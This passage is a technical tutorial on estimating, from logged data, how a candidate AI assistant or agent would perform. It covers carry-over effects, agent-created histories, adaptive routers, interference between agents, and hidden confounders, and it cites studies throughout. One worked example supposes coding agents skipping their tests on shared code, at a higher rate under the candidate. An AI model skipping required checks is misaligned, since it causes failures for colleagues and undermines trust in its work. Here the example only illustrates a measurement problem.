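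If both requests belong to one session, the cumulative weight works. An excellent first draft has a weight ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the ten users who then made a difficult request count as 80, and the 80 who got a generic draft count as 10. If the second request opens a new session, its weight resets to 1 and no longer accounts for the first draft.

| Second request | Difficult requests | Success rate |
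|---|---|---|
| Logging system, as recorded | 10 of 90 | 83.3% |
| Candidate, both requests in one weighted session | 80 of 90 | 72.2% |
| Candidate, second request treated as a new session | 10 of 90 | 87.8% |

The second row shows what would happen with the candidate. The third row is wrong by more than 15 points, even though its weights are correct and difficult requests are equally common whichever reply the system gave.

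The candidate does at least as well as the logging system on every kind of request, so its lower success rate is not necessarily a worse result. Li finds that the candidate gains 4.4 points on the logging system's requests, but the shift towards difficult requests then lowers its success rate by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind. Operators need the 4.4-point figure to compare skill and the 11.1-point figure to know how many failures users will meet.

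### Habits that outlast a session

With harm, the total is usually what matters. Suppose some users come to rely on an assistant and stop checking its work. With the candidate, harm would occur in 2% of ordinary users' sessions and 10% of reliant users' sessions. The logging system leaves 20% of users reliant. The candidate, which more often finishes a task than explains it, would eventually leave 50% reliant. If both kinds of user have equally many sessions, the weighted logs give

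0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%,

while the long-run rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

Balance is perfect. Reliance exists before the first action of a session, so it counts as a pre-treatment covariate, and after correct weighting 20% of users are reliant whichever action the system took. The candidate's weight ratios also leave the share at 20%. But the proof that reweighting is unbiased assumes the same distribution of histories, p(h), for both systems, and here the distribution of first inputs depends on which system has been running. The estimate of 3.6% is therefore right for the candidate's first day and then becomes steadily less accurate.

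An operator can detect the problem if it can link each user's sessions. Jackson's second diagnostic compares later covariates between users who received different earlier actions, and the later covariate can be the first input of the next session. Suppose that between sessions the logging system makes 5% of ordinary users reliant and 20% of reliant users ordinary. The reliant share then settles at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. If the candidate changes both probabilities to 10%, the share rises from 20% to 26% after one session and 40% after five, and settles at 50%.

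The operator can also use these probabilities to predict the long run without multiplying weights over months. The operator takes pairs of consecutive sessions, weights each pair by the cumulative weight of its first session, and counts how often users change from ordinary to reliant or back. In this example, the probability is 10% in each direction, which gives a long-run reliant share of 50% and a harm rate of 6%. Users who never return need their own category. The method assumes that the label "reliant" captures everything relevant about a user's past and that the probabilities stay constant. Either assumption could fail after a large change.

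If the measure of reliance is too crude for this, the operator can still bound the error. For any grouping of users or requests, the error is at most the share that moves between groups times the gap between the candidate's highest and lowest harm rates. In the example, this is 30% × 8 points = 2.4 points, which equals the difference between 3.6% and 6%. Li uses the same product to decide whether an offline comparison can be trusted to rank two models correctly, and suggests estimating the shift from earlier releases. Groups that are too broad make the shift look smaller than it is.

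Another remedy is to randomise by user instead of by session and to keep each assignment for weeks. Each user's whole record then has a single weight ratio, and the habits that form during those weeks are part of the outcome. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) combines older logs, which contain long-run outcomes, with a short experiment on the new system. On data from a music streaming platform, this method predicted long-term results more accurately than the feasible existing methods.

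### How much users change in practice

The evidence from language models is recent and mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received survey answers, and the third group's received no information about the user. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and said they were more willing to take its advice. The number of personal disclosures, about three per conversation, rose by 0.16 a day without personalisation and by 0.25 a day with the summaries. The topic also changed each day, which may explain part of the general rise, but not the difference between groups, because the researchers assigned people at random. That difference came from an exploratory analysis, and the summaries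 made no detectable difference to closeness, regret or the number of impossible suggestions people accepted.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day showed more emotional dependence. Since people chose how much to use it, dependence may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse.

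In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users. People settled on a way of phrasing requests within a few sessions, and their early phrasings recurred 5 to 50 times as often as others. If the same is true of other habits, the first system a person uses could influence their inputs long after an operator has replaced it.

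*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), by contrast, found that individual users changed little between the first and last quarters of their history in logs from Bing Copilot and WildChat, a public collection of chats. Changes in the user population were usually much larger. This suggests that the mix of users matters more than each user's habits, and a candidate can change the mix by affecting who comes back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live test of a retrained language model with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, but the total time users spent in conversation did not change.

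If 40% of users returned before such a change and it drove nobody away, the additional users would make up about 6% (2.6/42.6) of those who return. With harm rates of 2% and 10%, the overall rate could change by at most about half a percentage point.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects experience with recommender systems from 15 online platforms. Facebook removed some of its measures of content quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people searched harder at first, then came back less often. An estimate based on separate sessions would have favoured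 the wrong system in the first two cases, and in the third it might have counted the extra searching as interest.

Such reversals are uncommon, however. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the data supported the same decision after two weeks as after two months, and Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a Spotify experiment in which large effects on which podcasts people followed shrank quickly once the experiment ended. On the radio service Pandora, the effects of advertising on listeners could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Carry-over is therefore less of a problem for an operator who only wants to know which of two systems is better than for one who must show that harm stays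 below a limit.

### Histories that only the candidate would produce

An agent that edits files or calls tools creates much of its own input. If the candidate moves a file that the logging system always left in place, every later step happens in a directory state that appears in none of the logs. Overlap then fails, and it can fail badly even when the two systems take the same action at nearly every step.

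Suppose that at each of 20 steps the candidate has a 5% chance of doing something the logging system never does at that point. Then only 36% of its sessions (0.95²⁰) follow the kinds of history found in the log. If harm occurs in 1% of those sessions and 10% of the others, the true harm rate is 6.8%. Dividing the weighted count of harmful sessions by the sum of the weights gives an estimate of 1%, because the log contains none of the other sessions.

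Checking covariate balance cannot detect this, because the check uses only histories that exist, and the logging system's own actions can be perfectly balanced in all of them. The average weight ratio is a warning sign, because it is 0.95 at every step instead of 1.

The operator can also report how much is missing and bound its effect. If 98% of the candidate's sessions stay within the log and harm occurs in 1% of those, the overall rate must be between 0.98%, if the remaining sessions are all harmless, and 2.98%, if they are all harmful. If only 36% stay within the log, the same calculation gives a range of 0.4% to 64.5%, which is too wide to be useful.

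In practice, a candidate agent's behaviour quickly diverges from the logged behaviour. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured cumulative weights on four standard tasks, including a simulated shop and a set of household chores. When half of the candidate's actions were replaced by random ones, the natural logarithm of the weight reached a magnitude of 35, a factor of about 10¹⁵.

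They instead propose a world model, trained on the old agent's records to predict what the environment will return after each action. The candidate then interacts with this model. To test the approach, they mixed each candidate with different proportions of random actions, ran the mixtures in the real environments, and used each method to rank them. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one.

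| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Normalised importance weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted value function | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain importance weights | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Some of the apparent success of normalised weights came from ties, which arose because some numbers were too small for the computer to store. The test was also fairly easy for the world model, because most comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, ranging from fully competent to fully random. A correct ranking is weak evidence that a predicted failure rate is accurate. When the candidate does something new, the world model has to extrapolate, and its errors can build up from step to step.

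For customer service, the equivalent is a simulated user. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones. The user wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations but only 22% of the simulated ones. Simulated conversations were also more than twice as likely to have six or more user turns. Even so, the simulation ranked the best and worst of four agent versions correctly and swapped only the middle two. Its scores were less reliable than its ranking. The weakest version scored 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production.

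Simulating more of the conversation does not always improve a forecast. Williams and colleagues replay single replies, and they found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several turns. But they were estimating how often a reply contains misbehaviour, which depends less on what the user does next than the eventual success of a task does.

The most dependable remedy for a software agent is to run the candidate in a disposable copy of the environment. Files, compilers and tests then respond as they would in deployment, and only the people and outside services need simulating. The operator can start some runs from the beginning, to see which histories the candidate would create, and others from states saved midway through logged sessions, to see how it behaves in situations that already occur.

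### Logging systems that learn from their own logs

Many routers change their probabilities as results come in, sending more traffic to whichever model is doing well. Recommenders routinely do the same. The logged actions then affect the probabilities of later actions, including actions in other users' sessions. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a system trained on its own traffic keeps changing even when no engineer modifies it.

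The zero-mean identity survives. Let bᵢ be the probability that the system used for entry i. It may depend on all earlier entries, but once those are known it is a fixed number, and the system makes a new random draw. Therefore

E[1[Aᵢ = a] / bᵢ(a | hᵢ) − 1 | hᵢ, earlier entries] = 0.

Since this is true for every possible past, it is also true on average. The log only has to contain the probability at the time of each draw.

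Averaging the propensities over time is more dangerous. It was safe earlier, when we pooled logs from two versions, because the traffic each version handled did not depend on the results. Suppose instead that a router sends half of its first 100 requests to model B, whose true success rate is 50%. If B does well by luck, the router sends it 90% of the next 100 requests, and if B does badly, only 10%. Good and bad luck are equally likely, and B succeeds at its true rate in the second batch.

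| First batch | B's successes, first batch | B's successes, second batch | Estimate with average propensity | Estimate with the probabilities of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good luck | 30 of 50 | 45 of 90 | 53.6% | 55% |
| Bad luck | 20 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 41.7% | 45% |
| Average | | | 47.6% | 50% |

If B does well by chance in the first batch, the router gives it a large second batch that dilutes the error, but if B does badly by chance, the router hardly tries it again and the error persists. Weighting by the average propensity therefore makes B look worse than it is. Weighting by the probabilities in force at the time of each choice corrects this.

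If both batches contain the same mix of requests, an ordinary balance check passes with either set of propensities. A balance check on the request date reveals the problem. The first batch should make up half of B's weighted records, but it makes up 50/140 = 36% after good luck and 83% after bad luck. Any log from a system that learns should therefore include the date or the router version among its covariates.

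If nobody stored the probabilities, the next best option is to adjust for the router's scores at the time. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) argues that a recommender's past influences its new data only through its predictions, so adjusting for those predictions breaks the loop. This assumes that the predictions are in the log and that some randomness remains once they are known.

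Ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong even when the probabilities are correct. In the example, the second batch on its own gives an estimate for B with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points after good luck in the first batch and 22 points after bad luck. The overall error therefore follows a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, whereas ordinary intervals are built for a single bell curve. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) shows that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should. It proposes estimating the spread of each term from earlier entries only and giving noisier terms less weight, which restores the bell curve in large samples. Tests on 57 datasets confirmed the problem and showed that the correction works.

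Operators also often check results daily and stop when they like them. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) provides intervals that remain valid whenever the operator stops, using the logging probabilities in effect at each time. These intervals still need overlap, which gradually disappears as a learning router stops sending traffic to models that seem weak. Reserving a few per cent of the traffic for every model prevents this.

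If a candidate keeps learning after release, its performance also depends on the data it happens to collect. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) handles this case by fitting a simulator to the log and letting the candidate learn inside it. The resulting intervals account for the simulator's error and do not use importance weights. But if the simulator leaves out the other kinds of feedback in this section, the estimate will leave them out too.

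### Sessions that affect one another

Two coding agents that share a repository can break each other's work. Pricing agents in one market compete for the same customers, and a support agent that gives refunds too easily may attract more refund requests. Statisticians call this interference, and it violates the condition that one session must not affect another.

Suppose pairs of agents work on shared code and decide independently whether to skip their tests. The logging system skips them 10% of the time, and the candidate would skip them 50% of the time. An agent's session fails 5% of the time if its partner ran its tests and 45% if its partner skipped them. The agent's own choice doesn't affect its session. The failure rate is 9% in the log and would be 25% if all agents ran the candidate. But weighting each session by its own agent's ratio still gives 9%, because the two agents choose independently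 and the weights leave the partner's skip rate at 10%.

The balance check passes even if the operator includes the partner's choice as a covariate, because the two choices were independent and partners skipped their tests in 10% of cases whichever choice the agent made. Comparing outcomes by the partner's choice is a more direct test. Since that choice was random, the gap between 45% and 5% can only be an effect of one agent on the other.

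Weighting by the partner's ratio corrects the estimate. A partner who skipped the tests has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and one who ran them has a ratio of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so the result is

0.1 × 5 × 45% + 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% = 25%.

In general, each outcome must be weighted by the product of the ratios from every session that could have affected it, which brings back the problem of long products. With these probabilities, the effective sample size is 36% of the actual sample size for one ratio, 13% for the product of two, and 0.004% for the product of ten.

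Methods for interference therefore assume some structure. Zhang and Imai (2023), in *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference*, assume that people influence one another only within known groups, and that each person's treatment adds its own separate contribution to an outcome. The weight can then be a sum instead of a product:

1 + (r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 1) + … + (rₙ − 1),

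where r₁ to rₙ are the ratios of the n members of the group. For ten agents, the effective sample size rises from 0.004% to about 5%. The assumption fails if two actions are harmless separately and harmful together, such as two agents editing the same function in incompatible ways.

*Off-policy causal estimation in networks* (2026) covers more general structures, in which the analyst specifies which units can affect each other and how many of their actions can combine. The estimates become reliable in large samples only if the logging probabilities provide enough overlap for those combinations. The structure is often a map of connections between units, as in *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025), where two units are neighbours if treating one can affect the other. For coding agents, an operator could draw such a map from the files each session read and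 changed.

In a market, everyone affects everyone else a little through prices and supply, so there is no simple map of who affects whom. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) distinguishes a policy's immediate effect, given the state the old policy left behind, from the effect of its past actions on that state. Weighting separate sessions captures only the immediate effect. To include the effect of past actions, the operator has to treat the whole market as the unit and its shared state as part of the history.

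Randomising whole groups is simpler where possible. If the operator draws one setting per repository and applies it to every agent there, each repository has one weight ratio and all interference stays within the repository. The number of independent records is then the number of repositories, which may be far smaller than the number of sessions.

### Users who respond to the change itself

Reweighting assumes that users would react to an action in the same way whichever system produced it, but a difference in speed can break this assumption. In the example of ten log entries, the candidate had an estimated giving-up rate of 60%. If the candidate takes longer before each reply, and a tenth of the users who would otherwise have stayed leave while they wait, the true rate is 64%. Every weight is still correct and all covariates still balance, because no session in the log contains the longer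 wait.

An operator can sometimes bring such a feature into the log by randomizing it. Adding a random delay to a small share of the logging system's replies would show how users react to waiting, and the delay would become part of the action, with its own propensity. A new layout or a different tone can be randomized in the same way, but news coverage, a new product name or the belief that a model has improved can't, because these reach many users at once.

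Some of these reactions are temporary. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group, in which people who opened an updated application saw a special page about the changes. This reduced views of the regular page at first, but the effect was no longer significant by the end of the third week, partly because the special page appeared only once. Sigerson and colleagues cite a more informative example from Pinterest, where notification badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the long-run increase was 2.5%.

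Other reactions grow over time, as when people learn to ignore a more prominent advertisement or leave the service altogether. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that when users leave, clicks per active user may look unchanged while total clicks fall. If 100 users click five times each and ten of them leave, the average among active users is still five, but total clicks fall by 10%. Outcomes should therefore be totals per original user, with zeros for those who left.

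A system's reputation also affects which requests the log contains. Li notes that users who have learned that a model is bad at something stop asking for it. Suppose difficult requests have fallen to 1% of the log, and the candidate would succeed at 90% of them instead of 30%. The estimated improvement would be only 0.6 percentage points, even though the candidate might be far more useful once people learned what it could do. For the same reason, the log may contain few of the dangerous requests that people would send to a more capable system. Targeted tests can measure how the candidate handles such requests, but not how many will arrive.

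Users seem to notice new versions. Zhu and colleagues found that people whose habits had settled began to vary their phrasing again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had chosen to switch, so some may already have wanted to experiment. Inputs also change for unrelated reasons. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Comparing inputs before and after a release therefore does not isolate users' response to the change. A live trial with random assignment can reveal the part of that response that does not depend on everyone having the new system.

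### The five cases compared

| Case | Assumption that fails | Does the balance check show it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects outlast the session | First inputs have the same distribution under both systems | No, unless the operator links sessions and compares the next first input between actions | Estimate how users change between sessions, assign systems to users for weeks, or limit the error by the possible shift |
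| Histories only the candidate would produce | The log covers every history the candidate would meet | No, though an average weight ratio below 1 is a warning | Run the candidate in a copy of the environment and report the share of its sessions that the log does not cover |
| Logging system learns from its own logs | Propensities are fixed and entries are independent | Wrongly averaged propensities show up if the date is a covariate, but faulty confidence intervals do not | Use the probabilities of the time and intervals made for adaptive data, and keep some traffic for every action |
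| Sessions affect one another | A session's outcome depends only on its own actions | No, even with the other session's action as a covariate | Compare outcomes by the neighbours' actions, then weight or randomise whole groups |
| Users respond to the change itself | Users react to an action in the same way whichever system produced it, and send the same requests | No | Randomise features such as delay in advance, count outcomes per original user, and test requests that the log lacks |

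## Finding hidden causes and using a small live trial

A hidden cause influences both the system's action and the outcome but doesn't appear in the log. Whether it biases the estimate depends on how the operator obtained the propensities.

### Recorded and estimated propensities

Suppose an assistant keeps private notes on users who have complained before, and the log omits these notes. Of 1,000 users who make the same request, half have a note. The assistant refuses 60% of the users with a note and 20% of the others. Whatever the assistant does, 50% of the users with a note and 10% of the others give up, so 30% of all users would give up under any candidate.

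| | Refused | Gave up after a refusal | Answered | Gave up after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 300 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| No note | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 400 | 160 (40%) | 600 | 140 (23.3%) |

If the assistant recorded its propensities when it acted, each refusal has a propensity of 0.6 or 0.2, even though the log doesn't show why. The estimate for a candidate that always refuses is then (150/0.6 + 10/0.2)/1,000 = 30%, which is correct. An operator who estimates the propensities afterwards sees only that the assistant refused 40% of identical requests. The estimates are then (160/0.4)/1,000 = 40% for a candidate that always refuses and 23.3% for one that always answers. Refusals have no effect on whether users leave, but these estimates make it look as if they drive users away.

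The general argument takes a few lines. Write u for the hidden cause, b(a | h, u) for the logging system's probability of an action and m(h, u, a) for the average outcome. With recorded propensities, the weighted average is

Σ p(h, u) · b(a | h, u) · (c(a | h) / b(a | h, u)) · m(h, u, a) = Σ p(h, u) · c(a | h) · m(h, u, a),

which is the candidate's average outcome. A model fitted to the log can at best learn b̄(a | h), the average of b(a | h, u) over the users with history h. The weighted average is then

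Σ p(h, u) · c(a | h) · m(h, u, a) · (b(a | h, u) / b̄(a | h)),

and the last factor biases the estimate if u affects both the action and the outcome. A logged covariate x(h) doesn't depend on u, so summing over u first turns b into b̄:

Σ p(h, u) · (b(a | h, u) / b̄(a | h)) · x(h) = Σ p(h) · x(h).

Every logged covariate therefore balances exactly, however large the bias.

Recorded propensities are not enough if the candidate would also use the hidden input. Suppose half of users have a note, and the candidate refuses 90% of them and 10% of the others. An operator who scores the candidate on the logged inputs, which contain no notes, gets a refusal probability of 10% for everyone instead of an average of 50%. The estimate then describes a candidate without memory. The balance check still passes because it tests only the logging system's propensities.

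### A wrong choice with two million records

The mean weight doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London prove this for analysts who estimate each propensity by counting how often the action occurs. If f(a) is that frequency, the mean weight is

Σ f(a) · (c(a) / f(a)) = Σ c(a) = 1

for any candidate. The arithmetic and harmonic tests also pass, because they compare the propensities with the same frequencies that produced them.

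The simulation has a popular item, which everyone likes 70% of the time, and a niche item, which one group of users always likes and the other never does. The niche group makes up at most half of all users, so recommending the popular item to everyone is better than doing the same with the niche one. The logging system knows each user's group and usually picks the better item for them, but the log doesn't show the group.

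With 2 million records, the weighted estimate still favoured the niche item unless the logging system made many mistakes. Suppose the groups are equally large and the system picks the wrong item for a user 10% of the time. Of the users who see the niche item, 90% like it, so the estimate for showing it to everyone is 90%, although the true figure is 50%. With equal groups, the niche item gets the higher estimate whenever the system makes mistakes less than 30% of the time. The bias is therefore worst for systems that are good at tailoring their choices to users.

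### When a failed balance check is a clue

Spear and colleagues argue in their sepsis study that the weighted balance check must fail if the propensity model omits a confounder, but their condition covers all the covariates, including the omitted one. In the example with notes, 75% of refused users and 33% of answered users have a note, and weighting by the estimated propensities leaves these shares unchanged. An operator who could calculate these shares could also add the notes to the model.

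Spear and colleagues also suggest that balance would test only for hidden confounding if the propensity model were flexible enough, though they say they did not investigate this use. The algebra above contradicts this, because a perfectly flexible model balances every logged covariate and leaves nothing for the check to detect.

The check can still give a clue if the propensity model omits a logged covariate that is related to the hidden cause. Suppose 80% of users with a note write tersely, compared with 30% of the others. If the model omits writing style, 68% of refused users and 47% of answered users are terse after weighting. Adding style to the model balances it perfectly, but the estimate for a candidate that always refuses falls only from 40% to 38%, because style is a poor substitute for the note. When a covariate unexpectedly fails the check, the operator should therefore find out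 why the system's choices depend on it before adding it to the model.

### Common hidden causes in AI logs

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even automated systems at technology companies depend on inputs that nobody logs. AI assistants are likely to have several kinds of unlogged input.

| Hidden cause | Effect on the action | Effect on the outcome | Remedy |
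|---|---|---|---|
| Users choose the model | Developers pick a stronger model for difficult code | Difficult code is harder to fix | Randomise the model for some users |
| Routing rules | A router uses a cheaper model at busy times | Users wait longer at busy times | Log the router's inputs and probabilities |
| Retries | Users regenerate replies they dislike, and the log keeps only the last one | Persistent users are less likely to give up | Log every attempt as a separate turn |
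| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions change the reply | The habits behind the notes affect what users do next | Log the full text that the model received |

Recorded propensities can expose some hidden causes. Suppose an assistant refuses with probability 0.4, and half of all users try again once after a refusal. If the log keeps only the last attempt, the refusal rate is 16% for the users who retry and 28% overall. The test by action then gives 0.28/0.4 = 0.7 for refusals instead of 1. An operator who estimated the refusal propensity from the same log would get 0.28, so the test would pass.

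### What a small experiment adds to a large log

When users choose the model themselves, nobody can record a propensity. *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, by Jin and Syrgkanis, combines three sources of data for this case: a large log of users' own choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that runs each model on stored inputs. They prove that the experiment and the simulator together are enough to find each model's average outcome, though the log can make the estimate more precise.

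The experiment shows how users rate each kind of output when they haven't chosen the model, and the simulator shows how often each model produces each kind. Suppose 40% of users prefer short summaries and 60% prefer detailed ones. Users are satisfied 90% of the time with the kind they prefer and 50% of the time with the other. Model A writes short summaries 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. Model B is the default, but half of the users who prefer short summaries switch to A, as do 5% of the others.

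| Method | Satisfied with A | Satisfied with B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings in the log | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| Simulated summaries, scored by the log's ratings for each kind | 74.5% | 77.1% |
| Simulated summaries, scored by the experiment's ratings for each kind | 67.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is correct. In the experiment, short summaries satisfy 66% of readers and detailed ones 74%. The log overstates both figures because many readers have chosen a model that suits them. A rating of one model's short summary is also evidence about the other model's short summaries, so a small experiment provides more information than it would if each model needed its own ratings.

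The proof requires the simulator to reproduce what each model would write in deployment, and the experiment must cover the same kinds of output. Users must also rate an output the same way whether or not they chose the model. The result covers only models in the experiment, so a new candidate would have to be added to it. The user's hidden traits must affect the output only through the recorded input and the choice of model, which rules out unlogged memory. Jin and Syrgkanis say this condition generally fails in multi-turn conversations.

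They compared six ways of combining the data on news summaries and software patches. The outputs were real, but the researchers built the logs and experiments by sampling from these outputs with simulated users. For the summaries, written by 20 systems for 48 articles, they measured how accurately each method estimated the systems' average scores and how well it chose a system for each article. The table shows four of the methods, using 20,000 log entries. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

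| Method | Error in average scores, 100 experimental records | Same, 800 records | Average rank for choosing a system (1 is best, 6 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.109 | 0.060 | 2.90 |
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.048 | 2.83 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.048 | 0.048 | 2.04 |
| Features learned from the log, scores from the experiment | 0.023 | 0.019 | 5.62 |

The method that best estimated average scores was the worst at choosing a system for each article. Average scores matter more to an operator deciding whether to launch a candidate. Estimates from the log alone were surprisingly accurate, which suggests that the simulated users' tastes differed too little to cause much confounding. A doubly robust correction from the experiment reduced the log-only error to 0.031 with 800 records, but with 100 records the same correction raised the experiment-only error to 0.250.

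A few randomised records were as useful as many logged ones. With 2,000 log entries, the pooled method's choices scored on average 0.0128 below the best possible choices. Choices based on the experiment alone scored 0.0170 below with 20 records and 0.0121 below with 200.

For software patches, learning features from the log helped only when the score depended mainly on qualities such as a patch's size and focus. When the score depended more on whether the patch fixed the problem, methods that learned directly from the logged scores did better. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that no method is best in every case and that a live randomised trial should confirm any decision.

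### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

If no experiment is possible, an operator can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Namkoong and colleagues measure the strength by a number Γ (gamma), which limits how much the hidden cause can change the odds of an action. For any two actions a and a′ and any two values u and u′ of the hidden cause,

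(b(a | h, u) / b(a′ | h, u)) / (b(a | h, u′) / b(a′ | h, u′)) ≤ Γ.

If Γ = 1, the hidden cause has no influence. In the example with notes, the odds of a refusal are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 with a note and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 without one, so Γ is 6. In practice, the operator doesn't know Γ and tries a range of values.

Each estimated propensity can be wrong by at most a factor of Γ, which gives a simple bound. If only one decision has a hidden cause and the outcomes are never negative, the true average lies between the estimate divided by Γ and the estimate multiplied by Γ. With Γ = 2, the estimate of 40% for a candidate that always refuses becomes a range from 20% to 80%.

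This range is wider than necessary because it also changes what is already known. We know that 40% of the refused users gave up. The only unknown is how many of the 600 answered users would have given up after a refusal. A tighter bound by Namkoong and colleagues reduces to a simple rule here: the odds of giving up among these users can differ from the odds among the refused users by at most a factor of Γ. The refused users' odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. With Γ = 2, the odds for the others are between 0.33 and 1.33, which means that between 25% and 57% would have given up. The range for the candidate is then from

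0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

to

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 57% = 50%.

| Γ | Always refuses | Always answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 34% to 46% | 21% to 27% |
| 2 | 31% to 50% | 19% to 29% |
| 2.2 | 30% to 52% | 19% to 30% |
| 6 | 22% to 64% | 16% to 40% |

The two ranges meet at about Γ = 2.2, so only a hidden cause stronger than that could explain away the apparent harm from refusals. To judge whether such a strong hidden cause is plausible, the operator can treat a known covariate as if it were hidden. If frustration, for example, changes the odds of a refusal by a factor of 1.5, a hidden cause would have to be considerably stronger than frustration to overturn the conclusion. In this example, however, something important is missing from the known covariates, so this comparison should not reassure the operator.

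Namkoong and colleagues tested their bound on simulated sepsis patients. Hidden illnesses influenced the first decision, whether to give antibiotics, with a true Γ of 5. The tighter bound correctly showed that giving antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bound showed this only up to 1.75. In a simulation of treatment for children with autism, the ordinary estimate favoured the wrong treatment plan with a Γ of only 2. The bound showed that hidden confounding could explain that plan's apparent advantage.

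Hidden causes bias the estimates much more when they influence every turn. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which half of all cases are certain to end well and the rest badly, whatever the system does. At each turn the system chooses between two actions. With Γ = 2, it takes the first action with probability 59% in cases that will end well and 41% in the others. After ten turns, a session in which the system always took the first action is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to end well as badly. The estimated success rate is therefore 97% for always taking that action and 3% for never taking it, although the true rate is 50% for both.

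Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive the tightest possible bounds for processes that continue indefinitely. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) gives bounds for finite sequences in which the hidden cause takes a new value at every step, and finds that existing bounds become extremely wide when the cause persists. Users' traits persist through a session, so sensitivity analysis is most useful for single decisions or for sessions in which only one choice is in doubt.

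### Outcomes that the action cannot have affected

Another way to look for hidden causes is to estimate an effect that must be zero. A refusal today can't change whether the user gave up last week. Suppose users with a note also gave up 50% of the time last week, and the others 10%. With the estimated propensities, refusals today appear to raise last week's rate from 23.3% to 40%, so the propensity model must lack something that connects today's refusals to last week's giving up.

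Last week's outcome is another covariate, so this is a balance check on a feature that the operator deliberately kept out of the propensity model. An outcome measured after the action can also work if the action could not have influenced it, such as the same user's activity in an unrelated product that week. The hidden cause must also affect this outcome, or the check can't detect it. Notes about complaints would probably not affect how often a user changes their profile picture, so finding no difference there would be little evidence against a hidden cause.

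Subtracting the false effect from the estimate removes all of the bias only if the notes predict last week's outcome exactly as strongly as today's. Here they do, so both differences are 16.7 points and subtraction gives the true effect, which is zero. If users with a note had given up 30% of the time last week, the false effect would be 8.3 points and subtraction would remove only half of the bias.

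### Comparing the logs with a live trial

The strongest check is to run the candidate for a small random share of sessions. The operator can then compare what happens with what the weighted logs predict, starting with the inputs. If all the assumptions hold, every feature x of the history should satisfy

average of x(hₜ) in the trial = expected average of Wₜ₋₁ · x(hₜ) in the log,

where sessions that have already ended count as zero on both sides. Here Wₜ₋₁ is the candidate's cumulative weight up to the previous turn. A balance check compares parts of the log with each other, whereas this test compares the log with sessions that the candidate actually produced.

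The log should cover the same days as the trial. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a paper from Google, warns that marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand can obscure the effect of a new model. Assigning by user can also help the trial capture some carry-over between sessions.

In the earlier two-turn example, the candidate refuses 80% of first requests, and the weighted logs predict that 52% of users will be frustrated at turn 2. Suppose the figure in a trial with 1,000 sessions is 44%. Its standard error is 1.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Splitting the sessions by first action shows that the difference arises only after refusals, where 60% of users are frustrated in the log and 50% in the trial. After an answer, the figure is 20% in both. The candidate may be refusing more politely than the logged system did.

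An error at one turn affects later ones, so the earliest disagreement is the most informative.

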